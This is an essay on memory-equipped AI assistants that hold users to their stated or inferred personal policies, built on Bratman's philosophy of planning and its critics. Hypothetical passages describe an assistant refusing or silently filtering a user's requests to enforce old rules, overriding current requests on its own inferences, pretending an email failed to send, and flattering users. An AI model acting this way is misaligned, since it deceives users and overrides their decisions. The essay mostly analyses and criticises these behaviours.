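# AI assistants that hold people to their own policies: the risks of rigidity and overintellectualization

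## What it means for an assistant to track a person's policies

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude now store information about their users, so what a person mentions in one conversation can shape the answers in later ones. Some of this information is trivial, but some concerns the person's policies for how to live, such as when to work, what to eat, and which invitations to turn down. A policy-tracking assistant records or infers these policies and aims to help the person live by them.

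The case for building such an assistant comes from the philosophy of action, the study of intention and acting on it, and mainly from the work of Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman picks out three features of adult human beings: they reflect on their motives, they form plans and policies in advance, and they see themselves as people who begin and finish long projects. He also holds that certain policies, unlike passing desires, settle where a person stands. If he is right, a designer who wants an assistant to serve the user, and not just the user's latest impulse, has a reason to make it learn the user's policies. Critics reply that most people live much less by policies than this supposes, and that an assistant that holds people to their rules could harm them.

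### Plans, policies and self-governing policies

A plan, in Bratman's sense, is an intention about what to do later, and it usually starts out incomplete. Someone who decides in March to visit her sister in August has a plan, even if she hasn't bought a ticket or chosen a week. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, lists what such partial plans do. They settle a practical question, pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide action. The traveller no longer asks whether to go. She has to find a way of getting there, she rules out taking a course that would fill all of August, and when the month comes she goes.

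A plan would be of little use if its owner reopened it every morning. Elijah Millgram, a critic of Bratman, summarizes Bratman's theory in *Segmented Agency* (2013). Once people have adopted a plan, they need a special reason to reconsider it, which means reopening the question it settled. If they don't reconsider it, they can be expected to carry it out. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman stresses that people often leave a plan alone out of habit, without deliberating about whether to do so.

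A policy is a general intention to act in a certain way whenever a certain kind of situation arises. *Habitual agency* (Owens, 2017) gives the examples of running every lunchtime and eating only twice a day. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) describes someone who enjoys wine with dinner but finds that a second glass spoils the work she wants to do afterwards, so she adopts a policy of one glass.

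A self-governing policy is one level higher. It determines which desires and considerations count as reasons, and how much. Millgram illustrates it with a recruitment committee that decides, before reading any applications, to give great weight to an applicant's field, to use affirmative action only to break ties, and to ignore rank. Similarly, a person looking for work may decide that distance from home will count for a lot and salary for little. A review of Bratman's collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses someone who wants revenge but has a policy of not treating that desire as a reason for anything.

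On Millgram's reading, Bratman lets a higher-order policy represent a person only if it actually guides her choices, fits with her other self-governing policies and endorses its own operation, and she doesn't hold it merely because doing so is expedient. Its content must also match its function in her thinking. Millgram imagines a writer whose policy is never to begin until the pencils are sharp, the coffee is made, the literature is read and the filing system is in order. The policy's real function is to put off writing, but its wording doesn't reveal this, so an assistant that took it at face value would help the writer procrastinate.

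### How a policy differs from a desire, a one-off decision and a habit

A person can have conflicting desires without being irrational. In an example from Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), someone wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, while knowing that there is time for only one. Intending to do both would be irrational, because people use intentions to coordinate what they do, and this person could not carry out both. Policies are intentions, so the same demand for consistency applies to them.

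A one-off decision is also an intention, but it no longer applies once the occasion has passed. The diner with the one-glass policy may find that she prefers a second glass just this once. Bratman treats that preference as a singular commitment, which shapes her reasoning only at this dinner, while her policy covers all her dinners.

An observer will find it harder to tell a policy from a habit. Owens argues that a person who adopts a policy of running at lunchtime does so for reasons that make the whole pattern look good, such as health or the need for a break. A habit doesn't need a reason that stays the same. In Owens's example, somebody walks on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to get away from work and on Wednesday to escape a family row, and by Friday has a habit of walking daily. Someone who runs every morning to live longer, and then learns that running is more likely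 to bring on a seizure, must reconsider the policy because it has lost its point. But the habitual walker can intelligibly keep walking after all of the week's reasons have gone.

Owens adds that a policy has an "exclusion zone", a range of considerations that the person has agreed in advance not to weigh. In a wet country, a running policy excludes discomfort, such as a summer shower, as a reason for staying at home, but it does not exclude threats to health, such as a tropical storm. Hardly anyone spells out these limits when they adopt a policy.

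### An invented user

Ruth, an invented user, tells her assistant in January that she will run every day, eat nothing after seven in the evening, and accept no weekday invitations until she finishes her book. By June she has a sore knee, a friend has invited her to join a choir that rehearses on Wednesdays, and she has begun to doubt whether the book is worth finishing.

A standing policy is one that a person has adopted, or told an assistant about, and has not withdrawn. All three of her rules are still standing policies, but the events of June affect them differently. If her knee is injured, the injury falls outside the exclusion zone of her running policy, and she could stop running without breaking the policy as she meant it. If the knee is only stiff, that is the sort of excuse she wanted to rule out, and neither she nor the assistant may know which it is. The choir seems to be what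 her rule on invitations was meant to cover, unless in January she was thinking of drinks and dinners and never imagined wanting to sing. Her doubts about the book could remove the reason for that rule. The rule's wording is also flawed, because if she abandons the book she will never finish it, and the rule, read literally, would last forever. She has said nothing about the eating rule since January.

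### Reminding, filtering and resisting

An assistant that knows these policies can use them in three ways. The mildest is to remind Ruth of them. When she asks what is on her calendar for Wednesday, the assistant mentions the rule she made about weekday evenings and leaves the decision with her. Owens points out that a runner can get herself out of the door on a wet day by recalling that she has decided to run, without reconsidering whether she should. A reminder from an assistant can have the same effect, which is useful when rain is putting her off but less useful when she has a bad knee.

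Filtering means leaving out suggestions that would break the policy. In a June 2026 description of what it looks for in ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI gives the example that once a user has mentioned being vegetarian, ChatGPT should act consistently with that preference. Few vegetarians would object. But if Ruth asks for ideas for her free evenings, and the assistant applies the January rule, it will propose only things to do alone. She may not notice that the list leaves out somebody's choir, so it is harder for her to object than if the assistant had reminded her of the rule.

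The strongest use of a policy is to resist a request that breaks it. If Ruth asks for a message accepting the invitation, the assistant might ask whether she is sure, argue, decline to write it, or draft a polite refusal instead. These responses differ a good deal in how much they leave her to decide. Bratman's theory does not always support the firmer ones. Ulysses managed his conduct over time by having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the sirens, but Bratman denies that he governed himself while the ropes held him. An assistant that will not write Ruth's acceptance is somewhat like the ropes, but it restrains her less because she can still write to her friend herself.

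### Stated and inferred policies

An assistant can learn a policy from the person's own statement or infer it from remembered conversations, and current products do both. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* separates custom instructions, which are direct guidance from the user, from what ChatGPT picks up as conversations accumulate. Saved memories fall between the two, because the user asked for some and ChatGPT saved others that seemed useful. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* illustrates the inferred kind with a user who once said she likes Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Claude also saves topics on its own during a chat, and the user can tell it to remember something, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

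The difference matters first because behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone has a policy. Six months of conversations might show that Ruth runs every day, which would be equally consistent with a policy of daily running, a habit like that of Owens's walker, or a long series of separate decisions. She has committed herself only if she has a policy, so an assistant that inferred one from the pattern alone could hold her to a commitment she never made. It would also have to guess at her reasons, and without knowing them it cannot tell when the policy no longer serves its purpose.

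*A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) makes a related complaint about AI memory in general. It examines Google's March 2026 demonstration of a tool for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. The demonstration shows a block of text that summarises one person's stored memories, assembled from remarks made over months of chats. Gaertner argues that such a log records what a system inferred the person meant more than what she said. Once the text has moved to another company's assistant, a guess about her may look no different from something she said.

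An assistant can correctly infer a person's policy and still lack the authority to hold her to it. If Ruth asks an assistant to hold her to a rule even when she later objects, it has her permission to resist. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, contrasts this with relational schema lock-in, in which an assistant treats its own interpretation of a user as enough to override her current request without her permission.

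Users also have less control over what a system has inferred, though how much less depends on the product. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, and that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Anthropic lists everything Claude remembers under topics that the user can read, edit or delete. With either product, deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, so a rule can stay in memory after Ruth deletes the chat in which she announced it.

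By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, though Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that users can switch this on. The default protects privacy, but it could mean that Claude's memory includes Ruth's running as part of her routine and omits her knee as a health matter. The memory would then contain her rule without the best reason for bending it.

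Stated policies can also become outdated. According to the technology site Thurrott, OpenAI admitted when it redesigned ChatGPT's memory in June 2026 that saved memories often became stale, relied on users to update them and could contradict one another. One of OpenAI's examples was a user's remark about training for a marathon. The newer system updates memories automatically. That helps with old facts, such as a party that has already taken place, but people may still hold a policy they have stopped mentioning. Ruth may say nothing about running for two months because she has given it up, or because she runs every day and has nothing to report. The assistant then has to infer whether her policy still holds, even though she stated it herself.

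### Three charges

Critics of policy tracking make three charges. The first is overintellectualization, in that the account describes people as guided by explicit reflection and rules more than they are. De Mello Ribeiro argues in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance* that a person may even act autonomously without any self-governing policies. The second is rigidification, in that an assistant's reminders, filters and refusals may make a policy harder to bend or drop than the person's own reasons for it warrant. The third is that policies are the wrong target for people who improvise, since they fix little in advance and act for reasons by responding to a situation as it unfolds.

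## The case for serving a person's policies

All three charges concern a theory that starts from the modest claim that people have too little time to think everything through when they act. Bratman uses this to explain why people form intentions about the future instead of making each decision when it comes up. Deciding early lets a person think while she has the time. It also helps with coordination, because once she has settled some of her activities, she can fit the rest around them, and other people can fit theirs around hers.

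### From limited time to partial plans

In Bratman's example, he is flying home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening and has to get from his hotel to the airport. Because he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, he can rule out the afternoon limousine without comparing it with anything. He then weighs speed and convenience against cost to choose between the remaining options, a cab and a bus. His plans act as a "filter of admissibility". They reduce the decision to a size he can deal with, but he still has to work out whether the cab is better than the bus.

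On this view, an intention provides the framework for weighing reasons such as speed and cost, and is not itself one more reason to weigh alongside them. This role is justified only because planning as a whole helps people get what they rationally want. Bratman gives a similarly practical defense of keeping a plan that a person would have changed on rethinking it.

The framework works only if the plans are consistent, coherent and stable. Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* illustrates the last two standards with Anna, who wakes up with a toothache. Coherence requires her to arrange a way of getting to the dentist, and stability favours going once she has ordered the taxi.

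So far the argument is about usefulness, which alone would make a policy-tracking assistant little more than a good calendar. But Bratman came to think that usefulness only partly explains why coherence matters, and he told Stanford News that coherence is "essential to our self-governance". Peter Stone, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a 2019 review of Bratman's book of that name, doubts that any further explanation is needed. If a man said he intended to become a lawyer but had no intention of going to law school, Stone would ask whether he was joking, because Stone thinks coherence is part of what intending is. Stone may be right about intentions in general, but the case for an assistant still depends on Bratman's stronger claim, because a rule that Ruth found useful in January has no obvious authority over what she asks for in June.

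### How a policy could speak for someone

In *Planning Agency, Autonomous Agency* (2005), Bratman asks what it means for a person to direct her own actions when those actions also have causes. People ordinarily explain what someone did by citing her attitudes. For example, she worked on the chapter because she planned to finish her book. Bratman wants to explain self-direction without adding a separate self that controls these attitudes. For the person to be in charge, some of the attitudes must then have a special standing, and he has to say which ones and why.

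Harry Frankfurt proposed that a desire is truly a person's own when she has a second-order desire to act on it. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it just adds one more to a person's conflicting desires. According to a review of Bratman's collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman accepts the objection and replaces Frankfurt's second-order desires with policies.

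Policies help connect a person's life over time in a way that higher-order desires do not. Bratman draws on John Locke's theory that a person stays the same person through psychological links such as memory. Intentions are also links of this kind. When Ruth decides in January to finish a book and sits down to write in June, her January intention refers ahead to something she herself will do, and her June intention refers back to what she decided. A belief or desire could last just as long without referring to her earlier or later self.

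Policies make more of these links than single decisions do, because they cover many occasions. Policies about what counts as a reason go further, since they govern how a person forms her other plans. Millgram compares them to a spine running through a person's agency. Suppose Ruth's rule about invitations rests on a policy of giving her book more weight than company until she has finished it. That policy led her to make the rule, has shaped her evenings since, and now bears on her decision about the choir. Bratman conjectures that she governs herself when such policies guide her, because they do so much to make her one agent over time. In this sense they "speak for" her, though critics deny that unifying a person's life is enough to give a policy this authority.

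Bratman offers this as a model of one way self-government could work, and he leaves room for others.

Judgements about what is best often leave a choice open. This is Bratman's main reason for resisting the simpler view that these judgements speak for a person and that her policies matter only when they follow them. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a volume of essays on Bratman discusses a choice between a life of public service and a life centred on family. R. Jay Wallace, a contributor to the volume, argues that a person's talents, interests and emotional vulnerabilities usually settle such choices. The reviewer replies that they would settle a tie, but that these two lives may not be comparable at all, in which case an extra point in favour of one need not decide the matter. Being better at public service, and enjoying it more, doesn't make it clear that someone should be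 an absent parent. A commitment can then settle the choice. The reviewer adds that people who build their lives on such commitments need not think that those who chose differently made a mistake.

### The conditions a policy must meet

Many policies don't represent where a person stands, and the conditions that Millgram lists are meant to exclude them. One condition is that the person is "satisfied" with the policy, a technical term that has nothing to do with feeling content. Ruth is satisfied with her policy of putting the book before company if that policy doesn't conflict with another of her self-governing policies. But suppose she also has a policy of putting an old friend's requests before her work, and the friend with the choir is an old friend. The two policies then conflict, and Ruth has no clear position on the choir, even if she feels entirely happy with both policies.

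A policy must also endorse its own role in the person's thinking. Millgram gives the example of a university department with a policy of making procedural decisions by consensus. To meet the condition, the department must also have a consensus in favor of that policy. This condition is meant to stop a regress. If Ruth's policy needed a second policy to back it, the second would need a third, and Bratman would face a version of Frankfurt's difficulty.

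The person also must not hold the policy merely because doing so is expedient. If a publisher paid authors to adopt a policy of valuing their books above everything else, an author might adopt it and even follow it, but following it wouldn't show what she cares about. Millgram compares this to the attitude of academics who go along with a resolution passed at a department meeting. They apply it faithfully but don't regard the things it requires them to weigh as their own reasons.

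Bratman allows that "quasi-policies", such as ideals, could organize a life in much the same way as policies. Ruth may never have decided how much weight to give her book, but she may have had, since she was young, an ideal of being a serious writer. Including quasi-policies makes the theory fit more people, although Millgram points out that Bratman gives little detail about how they operate. They are also harder for an assistant to use than rules. "No weekday invitations" applies to a recognizable kind of event, whereas the ideal of being a serious writer might count for or against the choir.

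None of Ruth's three January rules is a self-governing policy, because they cover what she should do about running, food and invitations rather than what she should treat as a reason. If Bratman is right, the authority belongs to whatever underlies the rules, which an assistant doesn't yet have if it has stored only the rules.

### Sartre's young man

Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. Bratman imagines that the man sees the two as values that can't be compared, decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to go. Each decision expresses something he cares about, and nothing else he cares about outweighs it, so he seems to govern himself each time. Yet Bratman holds that this "shuffling" lessens his self-governance across time, because his first decision was supposed to settle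 the question and shape what he did later, but didn't.

Why should that matter, if he acted on his values both times? One answer is that intentions are meant to settle questions. Bratman used to rely on this kind of argument but now finds it inconclusive. An opponent could say that intentions are meant to settle a question only while the person thinks the reasons strongly favour the plan, and the young man never thought so.

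His newer argument compares one person acting over time with people acting together. When two people share an intention, each intends that they succeed partly through the other's intention, and each tries to make the details of their plans mesh. Similarly, a candidate who decides in the morning how to handle certain questions at an evening interview intends that decision to carry through to the evening, when she fills in the remaining details to suit it. In Bratman's metaphor, she is acting "together" with herself. He avoids calling this a bargain between an earlier and a later self, because the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later one breaks the deal. A better comparison is with the generations who built a cathedral, where the later masons could follow the earlier ones but not influence them. The young man who shuffles is like a mason who stops work on what was already begun.

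The claim is about how much he governs himself over time. If he kept to a broader plan of honouring duties of loyalty through both decisions, he still did so to some extent. Bratman objects that he could also have kept the more specific plan without governing himself any less at either moment.

The complaint doesn't apply to people who change their plans for good reasons. A law student who planned to specialize in criminal law might learn something that gives her conclusive reason to switch to tort law. Bratman says that sticking to criminal law anyway would be stubbornness, not self-governance. She can drop the specialization and still carry out her larger plan to earn a degree.

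### Ulysses, and one glass at a party

Ulysses kept to his plan because he was tied to the mast. For Bratman, self-governance over time requires governing oneself at the relevant moments along the way, so Ulysses's success was only self-management.

Cases where a person has only willpower, and no ropes, are harder to judge. Bratman considers someone who resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at tonight's party. She knows that at the party she will think it better to drink more, and that she would regret it afterwards. If she keeps to one glass, she acts against her judgement at the time, which looks like a failure of self-governance at that moment. If she drinks more, she breaks the connection with her earlier resolve, as the young man did. Either way, she appears unable to govern herself over the evening.

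Bratman's solution is to suppose that people care, perhaps without putting it into words, about governing their own lives over time. This concern is part of her standpoint at the party. Together with the morning's resolve, it may lead her to favour keeping to one glass there and then, so that she no longer has to act against her own judgement. It won't always, because something else may matter more to her. The *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes the concern as entrenched but contingent, so a person could lack it.

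The same concern could support keeping any plan, however pointless. Bratman tests this with a puzzle from Gregory Kavka, in which someone earns a large reward just for deciding to drink a disgusting toxin later. She gets the reward before the time for drinking, whether or not she goes through with it. Bratman thinks she shouldn't drink once she has the money, because she would regret having drunk the toxin, whereas the person at the party wouldn't regret having stopped at one glass. The connections that matter are therefore to her later view of what she did as well as to her original decision.

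With these qualifications, Bratman denies that his theory demands "an implausible rigidity". In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) says the argument leads to "a modest plan conservatism", in which a past decision carries some weight but can be outweighed.

### Extending the argument to an assistant

Bratman's theory is about people governing themselves. He also helped design an artificial agent, described in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988). The agent checks new options against its existing plans and normally drops any that conflict. If a conflicting option is important enough, an override lets it through, and the agent then deliberates about whether to change the plan. This agent filters options against its own plans, while a policy-tracking assistant would filter them against Ruth's policies. Using Bratman's theory to support such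 an assistant therefore extends the theory, and that extension needs its own argument.

The argument can start, as his did, with people's lack of time. If a plan saves Ruth time because she doesn't have to consider every option, an assistant that knows the plan can save her more. If she asks it to find a free week for a holiday, it can skip the week before her deadline without making her think about the deadline again.

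Serving Ruth's policies can also protect her from passing impulses. Late one night, stuck on a chapter, she might ask for help with an email telling her publisher that she is giving up the book. An assistant that sees only this request can't tell whether she has thought the decision through or is having a bad evening, so writing a good email will seem to be the most helpful thing it can do. If it knows how much weight she has given the book, it can mention this and ask whether she wants to send the email tonight. Like the woman at the party, she then has her earlier decision in view and some idea of how she might feel tomorrow.

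If Ruth hears the reminder and returns to the chapter because finishing still matters to her, she is governing herself. If the assistant pretends that the email failed to send, it may save the book, but like the ropes that held Ulysses, it takes the decision away from her.

Policies might also help against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A model that judges what Ruth wants only by her latest message has little basis for disagreeing with her. If she says at midnight that the book was always a stupid idea, agreeing will seem supportive. Her policy lets the assistant object on grounds that come from her, without imposing its maker's opinion of how she should live. This protection is incomplete, because a sycophantic model could just as easily praise a policy that deserves criticism.

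A similar argument applies to products built for engagement, whose makers profit when people keep using them. Such a product can learn from what Ruth clicks on at midnight, which is a poor guide to how she wants to spend her nights. If she has a policy about this, an assistant could use it to screen what the product offers her, provided the assistant's own maker doesn't profit from keeping her up. This argument is about incentives, and it doesn't settle the empirical question of how much an actual assistant would protect her.

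The strongest argument for serving a person's policies may be that some values can't be compared. An assistant with millions of users will meet some people who put a book before their friends and others who put their friends first. If it served its own estimate of the best life, it would have to treat some of them as mistaken. Serving their policies lets it help both groups without judging who chose better, at least where reasonable people could go either way.

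An assistant that took the theory seriously would treat Ruth's January rules as evidence of what she cares about rather than enforce them to the letter. When deciding how to respond to the choir, it would ask what the rule on invitations was meant to protect. If the rule was meant to protect her writing time, and she never gets anything written on Wednesday evenings anyway, she can join the choir without going against the policy that speaks for her. If the assistant held her to the rule anyway, it would be stubborn on her behalf in the way Bratman warned about.

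## The objection that policies do not speak for the person

Treating Ruth's rules as evidence of a deeper policy makes sense only if she has such a policy and it speaks for her. Critics of Bratman doubt both conditions. Some find a gap in his argument, while others think few people have the kind of policies he describes, or that other things guide what people do. These doubts matter more to an assistant than to a philosopher, because an assistant has only the policy that Ruth stated or that it inferred.

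### From holding a life together to speaking for it

Bratman moves from the claim that policies unify a person's life to the claim that they speak for her. Millgram calls this step the "Master Move" and complains that Bratman never argues for it, but introduces it as a conjecture or as something natural to suppose. Many things hold something together without speaking for it. A cover holds a book together, but a line on the cover need not be part of what the author is saying. Police may hold a state together, and censors may hold a church together, but the state or church does not necessarily endorse what they endorse.

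The book cover is a weak comparison, because a cover plays no part in weighing reasons, whereas a self-governing policy settles what counts as a reason. The comparison with the censors is harder to dismiss, because they help keep the church united and also approve and reject ideas. Those are the two functions Bratman relies on, yet a believer can still deny that the censors express the faith.

Millgram also offers a counterexample in which he spends summer afternoons working out how he would give away a fortune he never expects to have. His policy is to favour gifts that would put his name to something embarrassing, such as a Foolish Professorship of Philosophy. He elaborates this daydream year after year, so it helps connect his life over time. None of his other policies conflicts with this one, and if the money arrived he would probably follow it out of inertia. But the policy is still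 only part of a daydream, and it doesn't speak for him.

Bratman can answer the counterexample because he requires a policy's content to match its function in the person's thinking, and this policy's function is to amuse. That requirement excludes the daydream, but it doesn't supply the missing argument. Offering his theory as only one model of self-government doesn't help either, because the argument is missing from that model.

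Bratman's answer would be hard for an assistant to apply, because a daydream and a commitment can be worded the same way. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant that if her book sells well, she will refuse all interviews and move to an island. A year later, a radio station asks her for an interview. If the assistant has stored her remark as a policy, it may draft a refusal, even though it can't find out whether she meant the remark without asking her.

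Millgram's other difficulty affects the strongest argument for serving people's policies, that reasons often leave a choice open and a commitment can settle it. A driver going from Palo Alto to San Francisco can take either of two freeways, and if her values don't favour one, she has to pick. If larger policies also fill the gaps that reasons leave, people adopt them because it is expedient to have some policy or other. They would then be like the academics who apply a department's resolution without believing in it, a case Bratman's conditions were meant to exclude.

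This difficulty is more serious for some policies than for others. Someone who chooses public service over family life can believe that public service is worthwhile, even though its worth didn't require her to choose it, so her commitment is more than a convenience. Ruth may have good reasons to stop eating in the evening but none for stopping at seven instead of seven thirty. Her assistant should then give weight to whether she still wants to avoid eating late, and very little to a dinner at ten past seven.

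### Borrowed policies and inner conflict

Even if the right kind of policy would speak for a person, she may not have one. Bratman requires that it not conflict with her other self-governing policies. Millgram asks where people get these policies. If children copy them from their parents, their friends and the television, there is no reason to expect the policies to be consistent. A person could resolve the conflicts later, but the theory was supposed to explain what would make that resolution truly her own.

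He adds that policies can undermine each other even when they recommend the same thing. For example, someone with a policy of ignoring gossip might follow another policy that she picked up from gossip. Similarly, Ruth might tell her assistant that she never takes health advice from influencers, even though her rule about eating came from one.

Bratman's best reply is that people can gradually come to govern themselves. Millgram allows that someone can revise her policies one at a time while relying on the rest. She might then have a clear position on her work long before she has one on her family. This makes the objection less damaging to the theory, but it doesn't help an assistant tell which policies a user has examined and which she has merely inherited.

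Ruth's tone won't settle whether her policy speaks for her, either. Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) describes a man who was brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong. He sees no justification for staying married, but his aversion to divorce persists. Watson notes that people often express such attitudes in the language of values ("divorce is wicked") and feel guilty when they act against them. He nevertheless denies that wanting something because of one's upbringing is the same as valuing it. If Ruth calls eating at night disgusting and apologizes whenever she does it, she may be in the same position as this man. An assistant that took her strong language and guilt as proof of commitment could be mistaken, because inherited attitudes can produce the same signs as real values.

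Millgram also questions whether people should want their policies to be free of conflict. The Romantics worried that a person without conflicting attitudes to correct one another would be static and unable to mature. Frankfurt, who had his own version of the satisfaction condition, rejected this worry, but Millgram finds no convincing argument for this in Frankfurt's work.

Bratman can reply in part that his condition applies only to self-governing policies. A person who meets it can still have conflicting desires, and Bratman says he does not mean these policies to be immune to rational revision. But the Romantics were concerned less with conflicting desires than with conflicting views of how to live. They thought that people grow when one serious view challenges another, and Bratman's condition implies that neither view speaks for the person while that conflict lasts.

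An assistant that filters out choirs gives Ruth one less occasion to wonder whether her life has become too solitary. If it instead reminds her of the rule and that she has said she misses singing, she can consider both.

### How much people want to govern themselves

Bratman relies on people's concern for governing their own lives over time, in cases of temptation and in others. Without that concern, sticking to a plan that one could improve by reconsidering may look like what Millgram calls plan-worship.

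In his review of Bratman's 2018 essay collection, Millgram doubts that most people feel this concern very strongly. He thinks romance novels and thrillers show that many people long for a passion or an emergency to sweep them away. People also make their own lives harder to plan by having children or taking jobs that leave them subject to an employer's whims. With mobile phones, they have become used to rearranging their plans almost by the minute. Millgram concludes that self-governance is "at most a low priority", well below convenience.

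Some of this evidence is weak by Millgram's own standards. In "Segmented Agency" he argued that people often enjoy fantasies about things they don't want. Audiences like to watch free running in a Bond film, but most of them wouldn't want to try it. Readers of romance novels may not want to lose control of their lives either. Having children is also a poor example, since it can express someone's deepest commitment even while it disrupts their schedule. The evidence about phones is stronger. People who keep moving a lunch may say that they are only filling in a loose plan, which Bratman's theory allows, but Millgram remarks that the friend they stand up sees it differently.

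Bratman acknowledges that people sometimes want to lose control, and at one point he limits his discussion to those who care about self-governance. Millgram thinks this limit creates a new problem. A battalion commander who only carries out orders may not be governing his own life, but he is still irrational if he adopts a goal and ignores the necessary means. He seems to be making the same mistake as a self-governing person who does this, so the explanation should be the same for both.

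The limit is more useful for designing an assistant than for explaining rationality. If Ruth asks an assistant to hold her to her writing schedule, she shows that she cares about this sort of self-governance, at least for her book. She would not show this by mentioning the schedule in passing to an assistant that remembers it.

Even a person who cares about governing herself may not want to do it all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* raises this point against Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a full action must come from the person as a whole, much as a state acts through its constitution. A state that tried to make everything within its borders its own action would be totalitarian. Democracies come close to this in wartime, when they ration goods and direct industry, but in peacetime they leave most activity to markets and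 other arrangements. Likewise, a person may not need to govern everything she does.

Bratman would agree up to a point. He notes that aiming for as much self-governance as possible would count against taking a nap, so the aim he proposes applies only when a person is already engaged in a planned activity and her standpoint would support continuing it. But an assistant can check every request against its stored policies, including requests Ruth would never have connected with her rules. She might welcome that in the month before a deadline but find it oppressive for the rest of the year.

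### What people say and how they act

Critics of planning theories like to quote Watson's concession that it is "something of a fiction" to say that most people have coherent life plans and articulate conceptions of the good. Watson was defending a similar theory. He identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. He adds, in the sentence after the concession, that everyone has some fairly long-term aims and some principles they are willing to defend. The remark therefore counts against the idea that people have their whole lives worked out, but it leaves room for particular commitments.

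Bratman can accept all of this. He often describes the intentions that connect a person's life as implicit, and Millgram grants that people may be unaware of their policies or unable to put them into words. Ideals and other quasi-policies can fill the role too. With these additions, the theory no longer implies that people routinely consult rules.

But an assistant can't observe a policy that Ruth herself couldn't state. Millgram notices that other people face a similar problem with everyday excuses. When someone says that a rude remark was the drink talking, other people need some way to check, and they can't check a subtle distinction that exists only in the upper levels of the speaker's mind.

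A person's stated principle can also be worse than her conduct. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses the example of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but fails to do so. *Praise, blame and the whole self* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 1999) calls such cases "inverse akrasia". The person acts against her moral convictions and does the right thing, whereas in ordinary akrasia, or weakness of will, she acts against her better judgement and does something worse.

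Arpaly and Schroeder argue that theories which identify the real person with reflective reason, or with higher-order attitudes, cannot explain why such people deserve praise. They propose that praise depends on how well the motives behind an action fit into the whole personality, meaning how deep they are and how little they conflict with other deep attitudes. In her later book *Unprincipled Virtue*, Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for responding to whatever features actually make an action right, as Elizabeth Harman explains in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007). A review of the book stresses that Huck responds to the right reasons without recognizing them as moral ones.

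*Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* replies that Arpaly confuses unreflective responses with an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles. On that reading, Huck might half hold a principle of loyalty to friends, which a planning theorist could count as a quasi-policy. Another reply is that praise and self-government are different, so Huck could deserve praise for an act by which he did not govern himself. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* criticizes the use of such cases to show who someone really is, and concludes that philosophers who base responsibility on the quality of a person's will should stop talking about real selves. If that is right, the example neither refutes nor supports Bratman's view.

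Neither reply would help an assistant that had only Huck's stated principle to work from. It would remind him to report Jim, and would record the best thing he did as a lapse. The same could happen to Ruth on a smaller scale. Suppose she spends several Tuesday evenings with a neighbour whose husband has just died, then tells the assistant that she has been weak and broken her rule again. An assistant that considered only the rule would help her keep it next week. It would be better to notice why she broke it and ask whether she really regards those evenings as failures.

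### Ignorance of one's own reasons

Arpaly's example assumes that an observer can tell why someone acted. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (2018), John Doris collects evidence that people often don't know why they themselves acted. Candidates listed first on a ballot can gain several percentage points, although hardly any voter would give ballot position as a reason for choosing a candidate. The evidence is about large groups, so nobody can say which voters the order affected. Doris sees this uncertainty as the problem, because it is hard to rule out such an influence on any particular choice.

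An experiment by Hall and colleagues in Sweden more closely resembles a person explaining her policies. The researchers gave people in a park 12 statements about moral principles or current issues and asked how far they agreed, on a nine-point scale. Participants then read three of the statements aloud and explained their answers. The researchers had secretly reversed two of the three, so that someone who had accepted, for example, that an action could be permissible despite harming the innocent now appeared to have said the opposite. Participants noticed only 47% of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement. 53% argued unequivocally for the reverse of a view they had just expressed.

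Doris acknowledges that several famous findings in social psychology have failed to replicate, and does not rest the argument on any single experiment. This experiment is also limited as evidence about policies, because people who had expressed stronger agreement or disagreement were more likely to correct the reversals, and a survey answer is not a rule that someone has followed for years. But the result suggests that an assistant should be careful about how it confirms a policy it has inferred. If it tells Ruth that she avoids company on weekdays and asks whether that is right, she may agree and supply a convincing reason, even if the inference was wrong. It would be safer to ask her how she wants to spend her evenings, or to show her the words she originally used.

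Doris only partly disagrees with Bratman. He keeps the idea that valuing something involves giving a desire a certain role in one's plans, but drops the requirement that the person be aware of it. On this view, values show up in what people do, say and defend over long periods, and others may see them more clearly than the person does. A friend may notice, for instance, that someone comes home miserable from a supposed dream job. This version of the theory suits an assistant better than one that depends on a hidden policy, because months of conversation might reveal a pattern that Ruth has missed. The assistant would still know only what she chose to tell it, which may be a lopsided sample of her life.

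The same view gives an assistant a reason not to discard a stated policy just because Ruth often breaks it. Doris argues that an inaccurate account of oneself can still be useful, since someone who thinks of herself as keeping her promises may keep more of them. If Ruth describes herself as someone who writes every evening before she actually does, the description may help her eventually become that person.

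### Habit and skill

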